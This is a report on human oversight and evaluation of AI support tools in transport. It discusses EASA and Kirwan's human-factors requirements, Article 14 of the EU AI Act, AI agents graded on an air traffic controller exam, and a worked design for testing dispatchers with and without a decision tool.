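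Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, points out that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools and processes for meeting them. This leaves room for new technology, but two companies could claim to meet the same objective with evidence of very different quality.

Kirwan's *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* is more specific. It turns the principles into 165 requirements, phrased as questions for a design team, of which 51 overlap with EASA's. They fall into eight areas. (The numbers given for the areas add up to 167.)

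| Area | Requirements | A question or subject it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design | 5 | Do users help to identify hazards? |
| Roles and responsibilities | 30 | If the AI unexpectedly hands back control, does the person have enough information to take over? |
| Sense-making | 44 | Can the person see which data the AI ignored? |
| Communication | 21 | Do users know the limits of the AI's language abilities? |
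| Teamworking | 11 | Are there enough skilled staff to recover if the AI fails? |
| Errors and failure management | 13 | Have users seen wrong advice in simulator training? |
| Competencies and training | 18 | New skills and training |
| Organisational readiness | 25 | Staffing, acceptance, ethics and wellbeing |

Many of these questions would catch real problems, but none of the questions Kirwan prints would have the team compare people's decisions with and without the tool.

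### From a question to a design change

Between December 2023 and January 2025, Kirwan applied the requirements to three prototypes, usually spending a full day with each design team. The review of FOCUS, the assistant for startled pilots, raised 27 issues for the team to consider.

One requirement, that the means of interaction suit the task, led the team to redesign FOCUS, which originally relied on coloured highlights. Pilots in the first simulations liked the colours but found red too strong, and they suggested adding a voice. The team then added spoken prompts such as "vertical speed!". This is sensible because a pilot who is staring at the wrong display can still hear, but the review also raised the concern that a voice could interfere with other alerts in an emergency. Twelve pilots took part in a second round of simulations, but the analysis was unfinished when Kirwan wrote, so it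 was still unknown whether pilots recovered faster with the new design.

Another requirement is that the AI can explain itself in terms that make sense to its users. The FOCUS team judged that its design met this requirement because a screen to the captain's left summarised the AI's assessment of the situation. In the simulated emergency, a lightning strike, however, pilots had little time for explanations and did not use that screen. Kirwan suggests they might use it when the problem is less obvious, such as an electronics failure.

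A single yes can also hide a no to part of the question. One question covers both whether people avoid trusting the AI too much and whether they learn to recognise its mistakes. The recorded answer for all three prototypes is yes, but according to the notes beside it, nobody had taught the participants to recognise mistakes, and pilots and controllers did not trust the tools too much because they knew these were prototypes. That gives little reason to expect the same caution from someone whose tool has worked well for a year.

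The most revealing question may be whether the design removes any roles. FOCUS comes from a project that studied flights with a single pilot. Kirwan concludes that all the project's tools augment people rather than replace them. This is fair for the pilot who remains, but the overall concept removes the second pilot, who today could help during the 20 seconds when a startled colleague cannot think clearly. A fair test would therefore compare one pilot using FOCUS with both one and two pilots working without it.

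### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
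- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a button or a similar procedure.

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 covers the information a person needs and the power to act on it, but it sets no minimum time for acting. A veto button that a controller has two seconds to press would be hard to call effective oversight, but a regulator or court would have to decide that from the circumstances. Stopping safely can also depend on the person, as the software that sets the landing order stops safely only if the controller knows the traffic well enough to take over.

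The requirement applies directly to AI that serves as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic. Software that detects a car on the wrong side of a motorway and closes the lane would probably count, while an ordinary journey planner would not. Aviation, railways, marine equipment and road vehicles have their own safety legislation, and the AI Act mostly affects them indirectly. EU institutions must take Article 14 and the related requirements into account when they write new rules for AI safety components in these fields. Article 108 establishes this for aviation, which is why EASA is writing its specifications. A train dispatching assistant like ADA-PMB may not count as a safety component, because the signalling system keeps the trains apart even if the assistant gives bad advice.

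As passed in 2024, the EU AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for its rules on high-risk systems in road traffic management, and 2 August 2027 for its rules on AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Buyers and developers can check the current dates in the latest consolidated text of the Act. Aviation and rail rules will have their own starting dates.

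### AI agents take an exam for trainee controllers

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Project Bluebird tested its AI agents on an adapted version of the first course for new controllers at NATS's training college. The course lasts five months and includes about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional block of airspace called Medway. Developers could use these exercises to improve their agents, but they could not see the exam exercises, which are also hidden from human trainees.

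Each agent controlled traffic in three 30-minute exam exercises. It had to keep aircraft apart, plan ahead and deliver each aircraft to the next block of airspace at the agreed level. Instructors watched, graded each skill on a four-point scale and explained their grades in a report. A certified assessor then considered all the reports and gave a final grade for each skill. To pass, a candidate needs a satisfactory grade in every skill.

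| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Not satisfactory | Not satisfactory | Not satisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Not satisfactory | Not satisfactory | Not satisfactory | Not satisfactory |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Not satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

Neither agent passed. Falcon, the optimising agent, never let two aircraft get closer than the minimum separation (five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically), so software that only counted breaches would have given it full marks for safety. The assessor marked it down because in several situations it had not *ensured* that the aircraft would stay apart.

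Trainee controllers learn to give instructions that will remain safe even if they give no others. Suppose an aircraft at 20,000 feet needs to climb past another that is crossing its path at 25,000. A careful controller clears it to 24,000 feet and lets it continue only after the other has passed. An AI agent might predict that the two will miss each other by six miles and clear the aircraft straight to 30,000 feet. That works if the prediction is correct, but the two may come too close if the pilot starts the climb late or the wind changes.

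The written reports helped developers improve Hawk, the rule-based agent. In January it missed agreed exit levels three times, and its plans did not always account for the wider traffic. The developers changed its rules so that it identified conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position for later climbs and descents. In August every aircraft left at the agreed level. But some of this improvement may be specific to the exam, because both rounds appear to have used the same three exercises and the developers had read detailed reports on the first attempt.

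Carvell and colleagues also checked whether instructors agreed with each other. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded sessions, some controlled by trainees and some by agents. Their agreement on how the sessions ranked was 0.64, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). They were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees. This level of agreement is reasonable for such a complicated skill, but the instructors disagreed enough to justify having an assessor review several reports.

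A pass would show only that an agent could handle three exercises from a beginners' course, without having to speak to pilots, negotiate with neighbouring controllers or warn pilots about nearby traffic. Ninety minutes without a breach of separation is also very little evidence about safety. By the rule of thumb used for SMART's reroutes, it rules out only rates above about two breaches an hour. The college can rely on such a short exam for people because instructors have watched them for months and they have more training to complete before they control live traffic alone. An agent that handles three exercises well might fail a fourth in a way that no trainee would.

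Bluebird's simulator can provide harder tests. It reproduces the en route airspace managed by the London Area Control Centre, using records of more than 20 million flights, and varies how quickly aircraft climb and how quickly pilots respond. In *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026) argue that automated tests are still not enough because they cannot capture the judgements of trained controllers. They note that a full safety evaluation would also need to include rare events such as radio failures, which they leave for future work.

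The exam tests the agent alone, whereas a support tool will work with a controller. A controller might reject a weak agent's unsafe instructions or accept a strong agent's rare mistakes.

### Testing the person and the tool together

A good test of a support tool compares the person alone, the tool alone and the two together. Testers need the person's solo results to tell whether the tool helps, and the tool's solo results to tell whether the person adds anything to what the tool can do by itself.

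Suppose a railway wants to test its tool with 24 train dispatchers. It first defines what counts as a right decision, for example one that causes at most 10% more passenger delay than the best available option. It also decides what result would stop the launch, because agreeing on that is much harder after the money has been spent.

The railway then prepares 80 simulated conflicts. Each dispatcher resolves 40 alone and 40 with the tool, and the tool also resolves all 80 by itself. Half the dispatchers start with the tool and half without it, because practice could otherwise make the second arrangement look better, as it may have done in the Dutch trials of automatic train operation. The railway also swaps the two sets of conflicts between groups. The people who judge the decisions should not know which arrangement produced them.

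The tool should be wrong in some test cases, for reasons that occur in live operation, such as a missing closure or an outdated reopening time. Dispatchers need a fair chance to discover most of these errors, perhaps through a call from a driver. Similar calls should come in some cases where the tool is right, or dispatchers will learn to treat any call as a sign that the tool is wrong.

If the tool is wrong 5% of the time in service, 40 realistic cases would include only two errors. The railway therefore makes the tool wrong in a quarter of the test cases, then adjusts the results to match the real error rate. The table shows the share of correct decisions in invented results.

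| | When the tool is right | When the tool is wrong | All test cases (25% wrong) | Adjusted to service (5% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher alone | 88% | 72% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| Tool alone | 100% | 0% | 75.0% | 95.0% |
| Dispatcher with tool | 97% | 40% | 82.8% | 94.2% |

In the unadjusted results, dispatchers do best alone and the tool does worst. Adjusting for the real error rate reverses this order. A railway that looked only at the unadjusted results could scrap a tool that would raise its dispatchers' accuracy by seven percentage points.

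The designers can see what to fix from the conflicts where the tool gives wrong advice. Dispatchers resolve 72% of these correctly by themselves but only 40% with the tool, so the bad advice is leading them away from answers they would otherwise have found. If showing the margin or the time of the last update raised the 40% to more than 57%, and nothing else changed, dispatchers using the tool would do better than the tool alone.

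With 240 decisions on wrong advice in each arrangement, the drop from 72% to 40% would be far too large to be due to chance. But the test could not show whether adding a dispatcher makes the tool slightly worse, because that difference is less than one percentage point and the margin of error is at least 1.2 points. To find out, the railway would need several times as many decisions. Alternatively, it could treat the two as about equal and choose based on something else, such as the size of the worst mistakes.

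Dispatchers who see so much bad advice will probably become suspicious, and may catch more errors than they would at work. The railway should therefore also run some long sessions at the real error rate. If each dispatcher handled another 40 cases, there would be only about 48 wrong recommendations in total. That is too few to estimate precisely what share of errors dispatchers catch, but enough to reveal a large drop, such as from 40% to 15%.

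The railway should record how long each decision takes and how much delay it causes, because one bad decision can delay passengers more than ten slightly inefficient ones. It should also switch the tool off mid-session without warning and measure how long dispatchers take to regain control of the traffic. It should repeat this test after a year of live use to check whether dispatchers have lost skill.

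Questionnaires are still worth including because they can help explain the results and show whether staff would be willing to use the tool. But the airport screeners who gave a detector similar trust scores responded differently to its false alarms, so good ratings cannot make up for poor decisions.

Air traffic services could run a similar test, with controllers in place of dispatchers. Bluebird's simulator already lets people control airspace next to airspace controlled by an agent, and it records everything that happens. The missing part is an experiment in which controllers work with an agent's proposals, some deliberately wrong.

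The results apply only to the version tested. If engineers retrain the model, they can easily rerun the tool without dispatchers on the old cases and some new ones. If it makes new kinds of mistakes, the railway needs to bring dispatchers back to find out whether they notice them. The FAA distinguishes between "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, and "learning" AI, which keeps adapting, and wants separate methods for assuring the safety of each. A dispatching tool that adapted every night could change before the railway finished analysing the test results.
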